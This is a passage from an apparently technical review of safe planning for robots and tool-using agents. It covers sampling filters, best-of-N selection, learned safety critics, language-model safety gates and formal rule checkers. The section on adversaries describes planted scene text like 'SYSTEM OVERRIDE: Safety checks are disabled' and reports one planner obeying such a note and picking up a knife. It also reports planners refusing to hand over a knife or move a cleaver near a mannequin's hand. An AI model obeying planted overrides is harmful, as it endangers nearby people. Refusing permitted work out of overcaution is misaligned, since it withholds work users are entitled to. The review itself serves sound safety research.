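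The solver also helps show when no safe plan is available. If it converges on a plan that still violates a constraint, there is probably no feasible plan nearby, and the robot could switch to a fallback action. With sampling, if none of the plans drawn is safe, there may be no safe plan or there may have been too few draws. The robot had only two controls, which favours sampling, so the comparison is little evidence of how the methods would perform on an arm with seven joints.

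### Steering a diffusion planner

Like the diffusion policies that PACS filtered, a diffusion planner generates each whole plan through many rounds of noise removal, so sampling until a plan happens to be safe can be slow. Developers therefore try to steer the plan towards safety while it is being generated.

*Guidance* pushes the plan a little towards safety at every step, which encourages safe plans without guaranteeing them. *Projection* replaces the plan at every step with the nearest one that meets the constraints. Giaretta, Li and Azizan (2026), in *DiRecT*, object that a half-finished plan is mostly noise and has no need to be safe. Forcing it to meet the constraints pulls the process away from what the model learned. Their method applies the constraints only to the finished plan:

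1. Remove some noise in the usual way.
2. Predict the finished plan that the noisy plan is leading to.
3. Find the plan nearest to that prediction that meets every constraint.
4. Shift the noisy plan by a scaled version of the same correction, and continue.

At the last step, the method returns the corrected plan itself, so the constraints hold whenever the solver succeeds at that step. Adding a cost to step 3 is optional. Without one, the method approximates the problem of finding the least total steering that makes every finished plan safe. The amount of steering corresponds to a KL divergence from the unguided process, so the aim is close to that of rejection sampling, but the two distributions won't match exactly because of the approximations.

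Giaretta and colleagues added obstacles that were not in the training data and ran each method 100 times. The table shows the percentage of runs without a violation, with the average planning time in seconds in brackets.

| Method | Maze, wide gaps | Maze, narrow gaps | Robot arm among pillars |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 0 (0.3) | 0 (0.3) | 6 (0.2) |
| Guidance | 4 (3.6) | 0 (3.6) | 88 (6.6) |
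| Projection at every step | 22 (46) | 78 (113) | 77 (1.4) |
| DiRecT | 97 (18) | 94 (98) | 100 (0.7) |

The top row shows why simple rejection would often fail here. In the mazes, none of the 100 unconstrained runs was safe. For the arm, 6% were safe, so even a planner that could draw and check 16 complete runs in advance would find no safe one about 37% of the time.

DiRecT's remaining failures in the mazes have another cause. There the robot plans only once, and it can drift off a safe path into an obstacle while trying to follow it. DiRecT also adds computing time, and 98 seconds for one plan is too slow for most robots. In tests with up to 20 robots moving at once, DiRecT was safer than correcting plans only after they were generated, which suggests that correcting them during generation helps.

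Some diffusion planners use no recordings. The one in *Motion Planning with Model-Based Diffusion via Constraint Optimization and Adaptive Scheduling* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with a noisy plan, simulates many variations of it, and moves the plan towards their average, weighted by a written cost. The researchers explain that a strict yes-or-no safety check works badly here because it gives unsafe variations a weight of zero, so in a tight space nearly all the variations provide no information about which way to move. Their planner instead gives slightly unsafe variations a reduced weight, increases the penalty while violations persist, and corrects some variations with a solver. This solves the sampling problem but brings back the need for a written cost and a penalty to tune.

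### Sampling to decide whether to intervene

Sampling can also be used to check whether a single proposed action is safe. The filter in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) predicts where the proposed action would lead, then samples N ways to continue from there. If at least one continuation is safe, the robot takes the action and the filter stores that continuation. Otherwise, the robot follows the most recently stored continuation.

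This stored plan plays the same role as the verified braking manoeuvre in PACS. If every sampled continuation ends with the robot at rest in a safe place, and the filter accepts the first action, the robot always has a safe plan to follow, provided it moves exactly as the model predicts.

Filters usually come with a guarantee about safety. This one also has a guarantee about unnecessary interventions. The researchers prove that if

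N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1)

then, with probability at least 1 − β, the filter overrides an action only when a random continuation would have been safe with probability at most ε. For ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, this requires 757 samples. The simpler formula for independent draws gives the same guarantee with 350, since 0.9³⁵⁰ is already below 10⁻¹⁶.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because it depends on how the filter draws its continuations. When the filter used the cross-entropy method, which concentrates its draws around one route, the robot got stuck among obstacles and never reached its goal. The robot got through with the researchers' own method, which keeps 12 candidate routes that repel each other, so that some go left and others right.

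They then placed the robot at every free point of a fine grid, always at full speed and facing the same way. With 757 samples, the cross-entropy filter intervened at 5,730 points and their own filter at 4,672. At each of those points they drew another 100,000 continuations, and under either method fewer than 0.4% were safe. Both filters therefore met the guarantee easily, although the cross-entropy filter stopped the robot at over a thousand more points. The guarantee only concerns how rarely the sampler finds a safe continuation, so a sampler that never tries turning right can meet it even where turning right would be safe.

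### Choosing among the plans that pass

When several plans pass the check, the planner has to pick one. Picking at random preserves the policy's relative probabilities for those plans. Picking the plan with the highest score, called best-of-N sampling, can do better if a useful score is available, such as one from a reward model. This reintroduces a stand-in objective, but uses it only to choose among plans the policy has proposed.

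To see how far best-of-N moves from the policy, rank all plans by score from 0 to 1, so that a plan at rank x beats a share x of the policy's plans. The best of N draws has rank x with density Nx^(N−1). If no two plans tie, the KL divergence is the average of log(Nx^(N−1)) under that density, which works out as:

log N − (N − 1)/N

For 16 draws this is 1.8, and for 1,000 it is 5.9. Researchers often quoted the formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that, when the number of possible outputs is finite, the formula is only an upper bound. With two equally likely outputs, for example, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as the number of draws increases. The formula is nearly exact when every output is rare enough that the draws seldom repeat, as with long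 texts or detailed plans.

Best-of-N can make a plan up to N times as likely, so a large N may not be harmless even though the bound grows slowly. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives bounds for the Rényi divergences, a family of distance measures that differ in how much weight they put on the plans whose probability rises most. For the measure that depends only on the largest rise, the bound is log N, which corresponds to the factor of N.

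Suppose the policy proposes a disastrous plan once in 10,000 draws, and the score wrongly ranks it first. Best-of-16 then picks such a plan 0.16% of the time, and best-of-1,000 picks one 9.5% of the time. The benefit of each extra draw also shrinks. Beirami and colleagues show that the best of N plans scores higher than a single draw from the policy with probability at most N/(N + 1), which is 94% for 16 draws and 99.9% for 1,000.

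Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out when the extra draws stop paying. They compare best-of-N with a good policy that the planner would like to match. Let ε be the typical (root-mean-square) error of the score on plans drawn from the base policy. Let C measure coverage, which is how much more often the good policy chooses its plans than the base policy does. If the good policy always picks one plan that the base policy proposes once in a hundred draws, C is 100. For rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall from the good policy is at most about

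C/N + ε√N

leaving out constants and logarithms. Adding draws makes it likelier that a good plan is among them, which reduces C/N, and likelier that a badly overrated one is, which increases ε√N. With C = 100 and ε = 0.01, the sum is 1.1 at 100 draws, 0.41 at about 740 and 1.01 at 10,000. An average error of 0.01 may sound small, but a score that is perfect except for overrating one plan in 10,000 by a full point has exactly that error.

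Best-of-N is close to optimal when coverage is uniform and N is tuned to match. Uniform coverage means that no plan is many times more likely under the good policy than under the base policy. Without it, even the best N can leave a shortfall proportional to ε^(2/3), while another algorithm can achieve one proportional to ε. For ε = 0.01, these shortfalls are 0.046 and 0.01, again leaving out constants and coverage.

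That other algorithm uses rejection sampling in a different way. It computes a threshold from the scores, rejects every plan below it, and accepts each plan above it with a probability proportional to how far above it the plan scores. Suppose four plans score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. With the caution parameter at 0.2, the threshold is 0.33, and the algorithm returns the plans scoring 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in the proportions 8%, 33% and 58%. The caution parameter limits how much more likely any plan can become, whatever N is. Drawing more plans therefore cannot push performance below a guaranteed level, but choosing the best value of the parameter requires knowing how wrong the score is.

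In an experiment on school mathematics problems, scored by a general-purpose reward model, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, even though the reward kept rising. With the researchers' algorithm, accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

A quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits the same risk with a simpler rule. It picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of the policy's plans. In practice, a planner can draw N plans and choose at random among the top k, with q = k/N. Let h(u) be any measure of harm that is never negative. The average harm of the top k plans cannot exceed the total harm of all N plans divided by k. The expected total is N times the policy's own expected harm, so:

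expected harm of the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the policy

The proof does not depend on the score, so the bound holds even if the score is completely wrong. If the policy breaks the heirloom bowl once in 10,000 evenings, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 breaks it at most once in 1,000. Best-of-N is the case k = 1, where the risk can rise by a factor of up to N.

The bound is useful only if the policy's own risk is low, since it allows up to ten times that risk. It weakens when the planner applies a strict check first. If a share s of plans pass and the quantiliser takes the best fraction q of those, harms that the check misses can grow by a factor of up to 1/(sq), or 20 when s is one in five and q is a quarter. The bound weakens even more if the planner chooses afresh at every step. A quantiliser that picks from the better half of the actions at each of 50 steps can make a particular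 plan 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) times as likely, so the guarantee is useful in practice only when the planner draws and ranks whole plans.

The drawback is that the quantiliser limits how much a good score can help, because it gives up the best plan for an average one from the top fraction. That trade is reasonable at the dinner table, where the top tenth of a sensible policy's plans are probably all fine. It makes less sense for the coffee company, whose written cost is close to what it wants.

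### Driving planners that propose and score

Self-driving cars combine these steps. Many planners propose a large set of possible trajectories for the next few seconds, score each one and follow the best. NAVSIM, a benchmark that Daniel Dauner and colleagues released in 2024, rates the chosen trajectory by simulating it against recorded traffic. Its original score multiplies two safety factors by a weighted average:

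collision × road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

The collision factor is zero if the car causes a crash with another road user, and the road factor is zero if it leaves the drivable area. A zero in either factor rules the trajectory out, as rejection would. The remaining terms form a weighted sum, which can go wrong because a high score on one term can offset a low score on another. The time-to-collision term is 1 if no crash is imminent at any point and 0 otherwise. A comfortable car that stands still therefore scores (0 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.58. A comfortable car that makes full progress but comes within a moment of a crash gets the same score, though few passengers would consider the two equally good.

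Hydra-MDP, the planner that won NAVSIM's 2024 challenge, chooses from a fixed list of up to 8,192 trajectories based on human driving. For each trajectory, its network predicts every part of the NAVSIM score and how closely the trajectory resembles what a human driver would do, and the planner combines these predictions. The resemblance term matters for safety because picking the best of thousands of trajectories by a learned score tends to select ones the score overrates. The list itself doesn't show which manoeuvres are rare, since it includes each one only once. Favouring what people usually do makes the planner less likely to choose a rare manoeuvre because its score is too high.

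Park and colleagues tried sampling as a safeguard for a driving policy. The base policy, trained on recorded data to get cars quickly through a junction without traffic lights, caused collisions in 4, 12 and 15 of 100 test cases with three, four and five vehicles respectively. With the sampling filter and 757 draws per decision, there were no collisions, though zero in 100 cases is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. With five vehicles, the filter intervened in 38 cases, at least 23 of which would have ended without a collision anyway.

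## Using a learned model to judge whether a plan is safe

Rejection sampling can only remove the unsafe plans that its check detects. For collisions, that check can be a simple distance formula. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) lists failures that no fixed distance captures. A robot may spill a liquid, leave a stack unstable, topple an object by pushing another into it, or put something heavy on something fragile.

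As with the family's objective, people recognise a violation of such constraints when they see one but cannot write the formula. A learned check is a model trained on safe and unsafe examples. Like a stand-in objective, it will be wrong about some plans.

### From labelled failures to predicted ones

The simplest learned check is a classifier. People label camera images by whether there is soup on the table, and a neural network learns to predict the label. The classifier recognises a spill that has already happened, but planning requires predicting whether an action will lead to one.

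A safety critic, like the one in the FAITH filter, makes that prediction. Here its output, Q(s, a), approximates the Hamilton–Jacobi value after action a in state s, so a higher score is safer. Training needs a verdict h on each state, say 1 for no spill and −1 for a spill, and many recorded or simulated steps. For a step from state s to state s′, the critic learns to output:

(1 − γ)h(s) + γ min(h(s), the highest Q(s′, a′) over all next actions a′)

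The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and makes training more stable. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the bowl will spill on the next step whatever the robot does. The critic's target is then 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × (−1) = −0.98, although nothing has spilled yet. One step earlier, the target is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × (−0.98) = −0.96. Training thus carries the negative value back from the spill to the actions that made it unavoidable.

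The warning is weaker for spills further in the future. For an unavoidable spill n steps ahead, the target is 1 − 2 × 0.99ⁿ, which becomes positive at n = 69. If the filter accepts every action with a positive score, a robot that acts 20 times a second gets at most 3.4 seconds of warning.

Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *EigenSafe*, avoid the discount factor by predicting something else. If a policy always has some chance of failing, the probability that it stays safe for t steps eventually behaves like:

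c × ψ(s, a) × ρᵗ

Here c is a constant, ρ measures how safe the policy is overall, and ψ measures how safe one action is compared with others. With ρ = 0.99, the probability falls by about 63% over every 100 steps. An action with twice the ψ of another gives the robot twice the chance of avoiding failure. The critic learns ρ and ψ from the requirement that the average ψ after a step equals ρ times the ψ before it, with ψ set to zero once the robot has failed.

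They trained this critic for a robot arm that pours a bowl of almonds into a pan, using 150 successful demonstrations and 203 that ended in a spill or a collision. In one test run, the score dropped when the gripper got a poor hold on the bowl, well before any almonds fell. The critic depends on having failed demonstrations in its training data. Where the data contain none, it may be unable to tell a safe action from an unfamiliar one.

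A critic that works from camera images needs a shorter description of them. A world model can provide one. It is a network that compresses each image into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how each action changes that list. In 2025, several groups, including Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, built latent safety filters, whose critics take such learned representations as input. Failure can then be defined as anything a classifier can recognise in the images. Tabbara and colleagues point out that most of these filters have one definition of failure built in, so a new rule usually requires training a new filter. One exception, AnySafe, lets the user supply an image of what to avoid.

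### A filter that takes its rule in words

Tabbara and colleagues tried to train one critic for many rules. It receives the rule as a sentence, such as "avoid the milk box and the wine bottle", together with two camera views and the position of the robot's hand. Because the rule is part of the input, the same scene can get different scores under different rules. An existing robot model, π0.5, turns this input into 968 lists of 2,048 numbers, which the researchers average into a single list for the critic. Adding the rule to the robot's instructions may not be enough. In one example, π0.5 was told to open a drawer without touching anything else, but it put a bowl on top of the drawer.

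Training took place in simulation, on three kinds of task: moving a block to a target, wiping a dirty patch, and stacking coloured blocks in a given order. In the first two, a failure meant the arm came too close to an object named in the rule. In stacking, it meant the gripper was not at the block the rule named. The simulator labelled failures using exact distances. The experiment therefore tests whether a critic can follow a rule stated in words, but does not cover the spills and unstable stacks that motivated it.

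When the critic's score for a proposed action is too low, the filter samples substitutes. It draws 100 slightly altered copies of the proposal and, for stacking, another 100 actions from a second network, the actor, which learns to maximise the critic's score. The robot carries out the passing substitute closest to the proposal, or the actor's average action if none passes. With both sets of samples, the search takes about 220 milliseconds, but the robot has only 50 milliseconds between actions. The simulator paused during the search, whereas events in a real kitchen would continue. Using the actor's action directly takes about 43 milliseconds, which is within the limit.

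The table gives results as percentages over 50 scenes per task. The separate filters are the alternative of training one filter for each rule.

| | No filter | General filter, exact positions | General filter, cameras | Separate filters, cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block: runs with a collision | 76 | 46 | 46 | 56 |
| Moving a block: runs completed | 100 | 60 | 40 | 54 |
| Wiping: runs with a collision | 84 | 48 | 72 | 58 |
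| Wiping: dirt removed | 62 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Stacking three: correct order | 0 | 82 | 80 | 74 |
| Stacking three: runs completed | 0 | 48 | 52 | 34 |
| Stacking four: correct order | 0 | 94 | 64 | 50 |
| Stacking four: runs completed | 0 | 14 | 0 | 2 |

The filter reduced collisions but was far from safe. Poor vision explains only part of this, because nearly half the runs still had a collision when the filter was given every object's exact position. The arm also completed much less of its work with the filter on. The base controller follows a fixed plan, so the arm often jittered in front of an obstacle instead of going round it. The stacking results look better partly because the base controller always reaches for the nearest block, and the rule given to the filter specified which block came next.

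The critic responded to the wording of the rule. In scenes with two objects, the researchers sent the arm towards each in turn while the rule named only one. When moving a block, the robot touched the named object in 26% of runs and the other object in 74%. When wiping, the figures were 38% and 56%.

With objects that were absent from the critic's training data, such as a moka pot, the filter distinguished less well between the named object and the other one. In the block-moving scenes, the robot hit the named object in 52% of runs and touched the other in 60%. In the wiping scenes both figures rose, to 56% and 70%, so the filter was mainly intervening less. New colours made little difference with three blocks, where the order was right in 82% of runs, but with four blocks they reduced the figure from 64% to 44%. All the new rules had the same form as the old ones, and training a filter to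 avoid named objects does not teach it to keep a bowl level.

### Asking a general-purpose model

A designer can avoid training a critic by asking a language model whether a plan is safe, but the model's error rates matter. In an early test in 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues asked GPT-4 to plan how to rearrange blocks in Blocksworld, a standard planning problem, and then to judge its own plans. GPT-4 accepted 38 of the 45 invalid plans and rejected only 1 of the 55 valid ones, according to the review *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026).

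GPT-4 agreed with 54 of the 55 valid plans, so it might seem a good judge. But its false acceptance rate was 84%. It accepted 92 plans, of which 54 were valid, so the check raised the share of valid plans only from 55% to about 59%. In general, if a share s of plans is safe, and the check accepts a share f of unsafe plans and rejects a share r of safe ones, then:

safe share of accepted plans = s(1 − r) / (s(1 − r) + (1 − s)f)

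For 99% of the Blocksworld plans it accepted to be valid, GPT-4 would have had to accept no more than about 1.2% of the invalid ones. Even 99% may not be enough for a robot. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) calculate in *What "Safe Robot" Means* that a machine that acts correctly 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes in a day of 10,000 movements.

Tabbara and colleagues tested how well eleven vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, detect failures. Each model received images of 500 simulated scenes from two cameras, with a rule such as "avoid the wine bottle", and had to determine whether the robot had broken the rule. In half the scenes, the robot had touched or toppled the object it was supposed to avoid.

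| Model | Failures detected (%) | Safe scenes accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 56.4 | 95.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 55.2 | 77.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8 | 91.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.2 | 94.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.0 | 74.8 |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 85.6 | 35.6 |
| Five others | 0 to 9.2 | 98.0 to 100 |

The best model overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, missed 44% of failures that were already visible. RoboBrain2.0-32B missed far fewer, but it would have stopped the robot in 64% of safe scenes. The five models in the last row called almost everything safe, which makes them useless as checks even though it gives about 50% accuracy on a balanced test. Short clips didn't help. With ten consecutive frames, the best model detected only 38% of the clips that contained a failure. Many of the models also had trouble with simpler questions. GPT-5.5 correctly identified what the gripper was holding,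 if anything, in 46% of scenes, and Gemini did so in 74%.

Even a low false alarm rate adds up when a model checks every frame of a task. Gemini wrongly flagged 4.8% of safe scenes. If its errors were independent, it would interrupt 91% of safe 50-frame runs at least once. Errors in successive frames are probably related, so the real figure would be lower.

### Checking the task, each action and each release

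Newer models can control robot arms directly, and researchers have tried using models to supervise them. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces RoboRisk, a benchmark with 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a real arm. In some tasks, the request itself is harmful, such as putting a phone in water. Others require a safer route, for example when a laptop lies between a cup and its coaster, or a change of plan, for example when a cat has jumped into the basket. The rest test whether the robot ignores instructions planted in the scene and remembers earlier facts, such as an allergy. People judged every run and counted near misses, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand, as harm.

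LEASH, the safety system they propose, adds three gates to a robot:

- *The task gate* reviews the instruction and the camera images before planning starts, and can end the task.
- *The action gate* reviews each action before the robot carries it out.
- *The commit gate* pauses a long movement just before the gripper opens or the robot pours something, since a release that looked safe at the start may no longer be.

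Each gate uses a decision model, which is fast because it returns a score instead of text, and compares the score with a threshold. If the action or commit gate blocks a proposal, the planner must propose something else or stop. The planner and the gates all receive the same 13 written safety rules. The table shows the percentage of runs with harm.

| Planner | Simulation, without LEASH | Simulation, with LEASH | Real arm, without LEASH | Real arm, with LEASH |
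|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5 | 1.4 | 38 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1 | 5.8 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | 23 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2 | 12.7 | – | – |
| Grok 4.7 | – | – | 77 | 38 |

The reduction in harm cannot all be attributed to the gates, because the planners without LEASH also lacked the safety rules. The planners may have prevented much of the harm themselves. In simulation, the default decision model, Jev, blocked only about 52% of unsafe tasks, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol refused all the harmful requests that it missed. The results on the real arm come from only 13 runs per planner and setup, and no harm in 13 runs is consistent with a true harm rate of up to about 21%.

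Jev's false acceptance rate for tasks was about 48%, much lower than GPT-4's 84% in 2023, although the two models judged different things. If Jev were equally accurate on the Blocksworld plans and rejected no valid ones, the share of accepted plans that are valid would rise from 55% to about 72%. A rival decision model from OpenAI blocked only about 20% of unsafe tasks. The most accurate model at judging tasks was GPT-6 Luna, a general-purpose model that caused harm in 61% of simulated runs when it was the planner. It took about 12 seconds per review, compared with 1.5 to 2 seconds for the decision models.

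For the other two gates, Zhu and colleagues report accuracies of 98% to 100%. These figures are the share of approved actions that turned out to be safe, which depends heavily on the planner. With GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol proposing the actions, each gate approved at most two unsafe ones out of 846 or more. With GPT-6 Luna, between 25 and 33 unsafe actions passed the action gate. Neither a false acceptance rate nor a false rejection rate can be worked out from these figures, because the robot never carried out the rejected actions and nobody labelled them.

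### Choosing among many plans

Rejection sampling makes a check's errors more common among the accepted plans, as it does with faults the check ignores. Suppose a check accepts every safe plan and 1% of unsafe ones. If 20% of the policy's plans are safe, about 4% of the accepted plans are unsafe, but that rises to about 50% if only 1% of the policy's plans are safe.

The effect is worst when no plan is safe and the robot should use its fallback action. If one plan in a hundred is safe, a planner that draws 459 plans will draw at least one safe plan 99% of the time. If no plan is safe and the check wrongly passes 1% of unsafe plans, with independent errors, the same number of draws will let at least one unsafe plan pass 99% of the time.

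Picking the plan with the highest safety score adds to the danger, because best-of-N sampling favours plans whose safety the model overestimates. Jang and colleagues saw this in their almond task. At each step, their robot drew 50 candidate actions, ranked them by score and carried out the one at a chosen rank. Higher ranks generally led to more safe and successful runs, but the top-ranked action did worse than the tenth. They attribute this to actions unlike anything in the training data, which can get unwarranted high scores. Each rank had only 20 trials, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

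Choosing an action to maximise the score sometimes works well. Tabbara and colleagues usually take the closest substitute that passes, but they also tested taking the action of the actor, which learns to maximise the score. In the block-moving and wiping tasks, the actor's action led to fewer collisions than the closest substitute in three of four comparisons and more in the fourth. This is probably because the actor and critic learned together in the simulator, so the results of the actor's preferred actions could be used to correct the critic's scores. The almond critic learned only from recordings, so nothing corrected its scores for unfamiliar actions.

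### Adversaries

An adversary can deliberately search for the errors that sampling finds only by accident. If a check accepts one in every 100 unsafe plans, someone who can test unsafe plans against it will find one that passes after about 100 attempts and can then reuse it. Knowing the check's weaknesses shortens the search. For example, the language-conditioned filter often failed when the arm and an obstacle overlapped in the main camera's view, because without depth information it could not determine whether they were touching.

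An attacker can also place text in the scene. RoboRisk includes notes such as "SYSTEM OVERRIDE: Safety checks are disabled", followed by a dangerous instruction. Zhu and colleagues saw only one such attack succeed against the stronger planners, when GPT-6.1 Sol followed a message on a tablet and picked up a knife. These notes were written for the planner. The benchmark doesn't test whether an attacker could write notes for the gates instead, which is possible because they receive the same camera images.

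Planners that optimise a written formula also have weaknesses. In *Adversarial Attacks on Optimization based Planners*, Vemprala and Kapoor (2020) simulated a hostile robot that positions itself to make another robot's planning problem hard to solve. In a crowded space, the planners reached their goal in 84% to 98% of runs without the hostile robot and in 10% to 16% with it. When the other robot moved at random instead, they succeeded in 90% of runs. Giving collisions more weight in the objective raised success under attack to between 44% and 53%.

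An attack on a solver is easier to notice than an attack on a learned check. An attacked solver takes longer than usual or returns a path that hits something, and a planner can detect these failures with a time limit and a collision test on the finished path. The planner can then switch to a fallback action, although an attacker who only wanted to stop the robot has still succeeded. When a learned check wrongly approves a plan, its output looks the same as a correct approval. A solver that uses a learned check as one of its constraints is open to both kinds of attack.

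### What a stricter check costs

Some defences are easy to add. In LEASH, the planner receives a gate's refusal but not its score, and the shared rules forbid resubmitting the same action unchanged. Both measures make it harder for a planner to gradually find the gate's mistakes. Drawing fewer plans also gives a check fewer chances to fail, but the robot must then use its fallback action more often.

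A second check can catch unsafe plans that the first one misses. Suppose each check accepts 15% of unsafe plans and rejects 5% of safe ones, and their errors are independent. Requiring both to accept a plan then lets through about 2% of unsafe plans and rejects almost 10% of safe ones. Two models that see the same images and learned from similar data will often make the same mistakes, so the real gain is smaller.

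Raising the threshold of a single check also reduces the number of dangers missed but increases the number of safe plans refused. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) measure this trade-off for text in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*. A language model writes an answer one token, or piece of a word, at a time. Their check estimates V, the probability that the base model would finish the answer safely from that point. The filter draws candidates for the next token and takes the first with a V of at least c, the threshold. If none passes, it takes the one with the highest V.

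Because V concerns the finished answer, this method avoids a weakness of checking one step at a time. In the vase example, where there are few safe plans on the left, V would be 0.1 after a step to the left and 0.9 after a step to the right, so a threshold of 0.5 rules out the step to the left immediately.

The number of safe answers that the filter disturbs has a limit. Suppose 90 of every 100 answers to a prompt would be safe, and c is 0.5. If V is exact, fewer than half of the answers in which V falls below 0.5 would have ended safely. The filter therefore disturbs fewer safe answers than unsafe ones. There are only 10 unsafe ones, so it disturbs at most 10 of the 90 safe ones, or 11%. In general, if a share p of answers is safe:

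share of safe answers disturbed ≤ c(1 − p) / ((1 − c)p)

Lowering c to 0.2 reduces the limit to 2.8% but lets through more answers that end badly. A learned estimate of V is not exact, so the researchers choose c by testing the filter on held-out safe answers.

On three collections of prompts, the filter raised the share of harmless answers from 84% to 93.5%, from 76% to 93.5%, and from 86% to 92.5%. The settings used for these results allowed it to interfere with up to 45%, 85% and 65% of safe answers. The user still gets an answer in those cases, so this is less of a problem than a robot stopping. The same language model, Llama 3.1 8B, labelled the training data and graded the results, so the improvement partly reflects how well the filter learned to predict that model's labels.

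Robots lose more when a safeguard is too strict. In RoboRisk's simulated memory tasks, GPT-6 Astra caused no harm even without LEASH, but adding LEASH cut its safe completions from 67% to 49%. Safe completion also depends on the gate model. In the tasks that needed a safer route, the same planner safely completed 60% of runs with Jev in the gates and 87% with the slower GPT-6 Luna, and caused no harm with either.

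The planner can also be too cautious on its own. On the real robot arm, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon never managed to hand over a knife or move a cleaver around a mannequin's hand, which stood in for a person's, with or without LEASH. When the researchers replaced the mannequin's arm with a phone or a power strip, the same models started work at once.

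## Checking plans against written rules

A family that cannot describe a well-cleared table can still state some rules for clearing it, such as "scrape a plate before you stack it". Once someone writes a rule in a formal language, a program can test any plan against it. The check needs no training examples and makes no random errors. It can still pass an unsafe plan if the formal rule differs from what the family meant, or if the plan has effects that the checker did not predict.

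### From a sentence to a verdict

The scraping rule is about the order of two events. Temporal logic can express this because it adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. For plate 1, the rule becomes:

¬stacked(plate1) W scraped(plate1)

The symbol ¬ means "not". The operator W, or "weak until", means that the plate stays unstacked until the robot scrapes it, or for the whole plan if the robot never does. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard language for planning problems, has a form for such rules in its third version, with the later event written first:

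(sometime-before (stacked plate1) (scraped plate1))

To test a plan, the checker needs the starting state and each action's preconditions, which must hold before the action, and effects, which hold after it. For example, the robot must be holding a plate before it can stack it. Suppose the robot plans to pick up plate 1, stack it, pick up plate 2, scrape it and stack it. The checker works out the state after each action. Every precondition holds and both plates end up stacked, but the checker reports a violation at step 2, where the robot stacks plate 1 without having scraped it. A check of only the final state would miss this violation.

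*SafeGen-LLM* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses an established checker called VAL to sort plans into five groups: unreadable plans, plans that break a safety rule, plans with an action whose precondition fails, plans that miss the goal, and successful plans. The planner can use the verdict and the failed step to repair the plan. An exact check can safely give the planner more detail than LEASH's learned gates did, although the planner may still find gaps in the rules.

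### Soteria: checking before and during execution

One replay is enough to check a fixed plan, but a plan with branches is safe only if every path through it is safe. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) checks branching plans for language-model agents that call software tools, for example to cancel an airline booking.

For each domain, a language model first drafts formal rules from the written policy, and people check them clause by clause. This took a few hours per domain and produced between 24 and 41 rules. One airline rule requires the agent, before cancelling a reservation, to confirm that none of its flights has flown. Another requires the refund amount to come from a lookup of the same reservation, so that the agent cannot invent it. Each tool also has a contract that specifies the conditions its inputs must meet and the conditions its results will meet.

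Soteria then handles a request in four steps:

1. *Planning.* The model writes the plan as a small program of tool calls and conditions, reusing verified sub-plans for standard procedures such as refunds. A cancellation plan might look up the booking, cancel it if it is at most 24 hours old, and otherwise refuse.
2. *Verification.* Before the agent calls any tool, a program verifier called Dafny tries to prove that every call meets its contract, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path obeys every rule. It rejects the cancellation plan above, which never checks whether a flight has flown. The model sees what failed and can try again, up to a limit of eight retries in the tests. If no plan passes completely, Soteria uses the one that came closest.
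3. *Enforcement.* A language model carries out the plan but may depart from it. A monitor therefore compares each proposed call with the contracts and rules, taking earlier calls into account, and blocks any call that would break one. It also stops the run if a tool's result does not match its contract.
4. *Recovery.* The agent sees which steps of the plan remain, so it can choose another one after a blocked call. If the plan offers no alternative, the agent has to find its own way forward.

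The researchers tested four language models on 207 tasks in airline service, retail service and Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks such as editing files. A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule. For each model, the table compares the success rate, in per cent, with that of the best of four baselines. One baseline had no safeguards, one used a language model as a judge, and two used rule-based monitors.

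| Benchmark | Best baseline, average of four models | Soteria, average of four models | Best baseline, Claude Opus 4.6 | Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50 tasks) | 43 | 70 | 56 | 88 |
| Retail (114 tasks) | 34 | 57 | 47 | 90 |
| Toolathlon (43 tasks) | 5 | 14 | 12 | 19 |

Across all the combinations, Soteria's average success rate was 1.7 times that of the best baselines. It also had no violations, whereas no baseline avoided them in more than 93% of tasks. The design should produce zero violations, because the monitor enforces the same rules that define a violation. The researchers also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. The result therefore shows that the monitor works, but not that the rules captured the whole policy.

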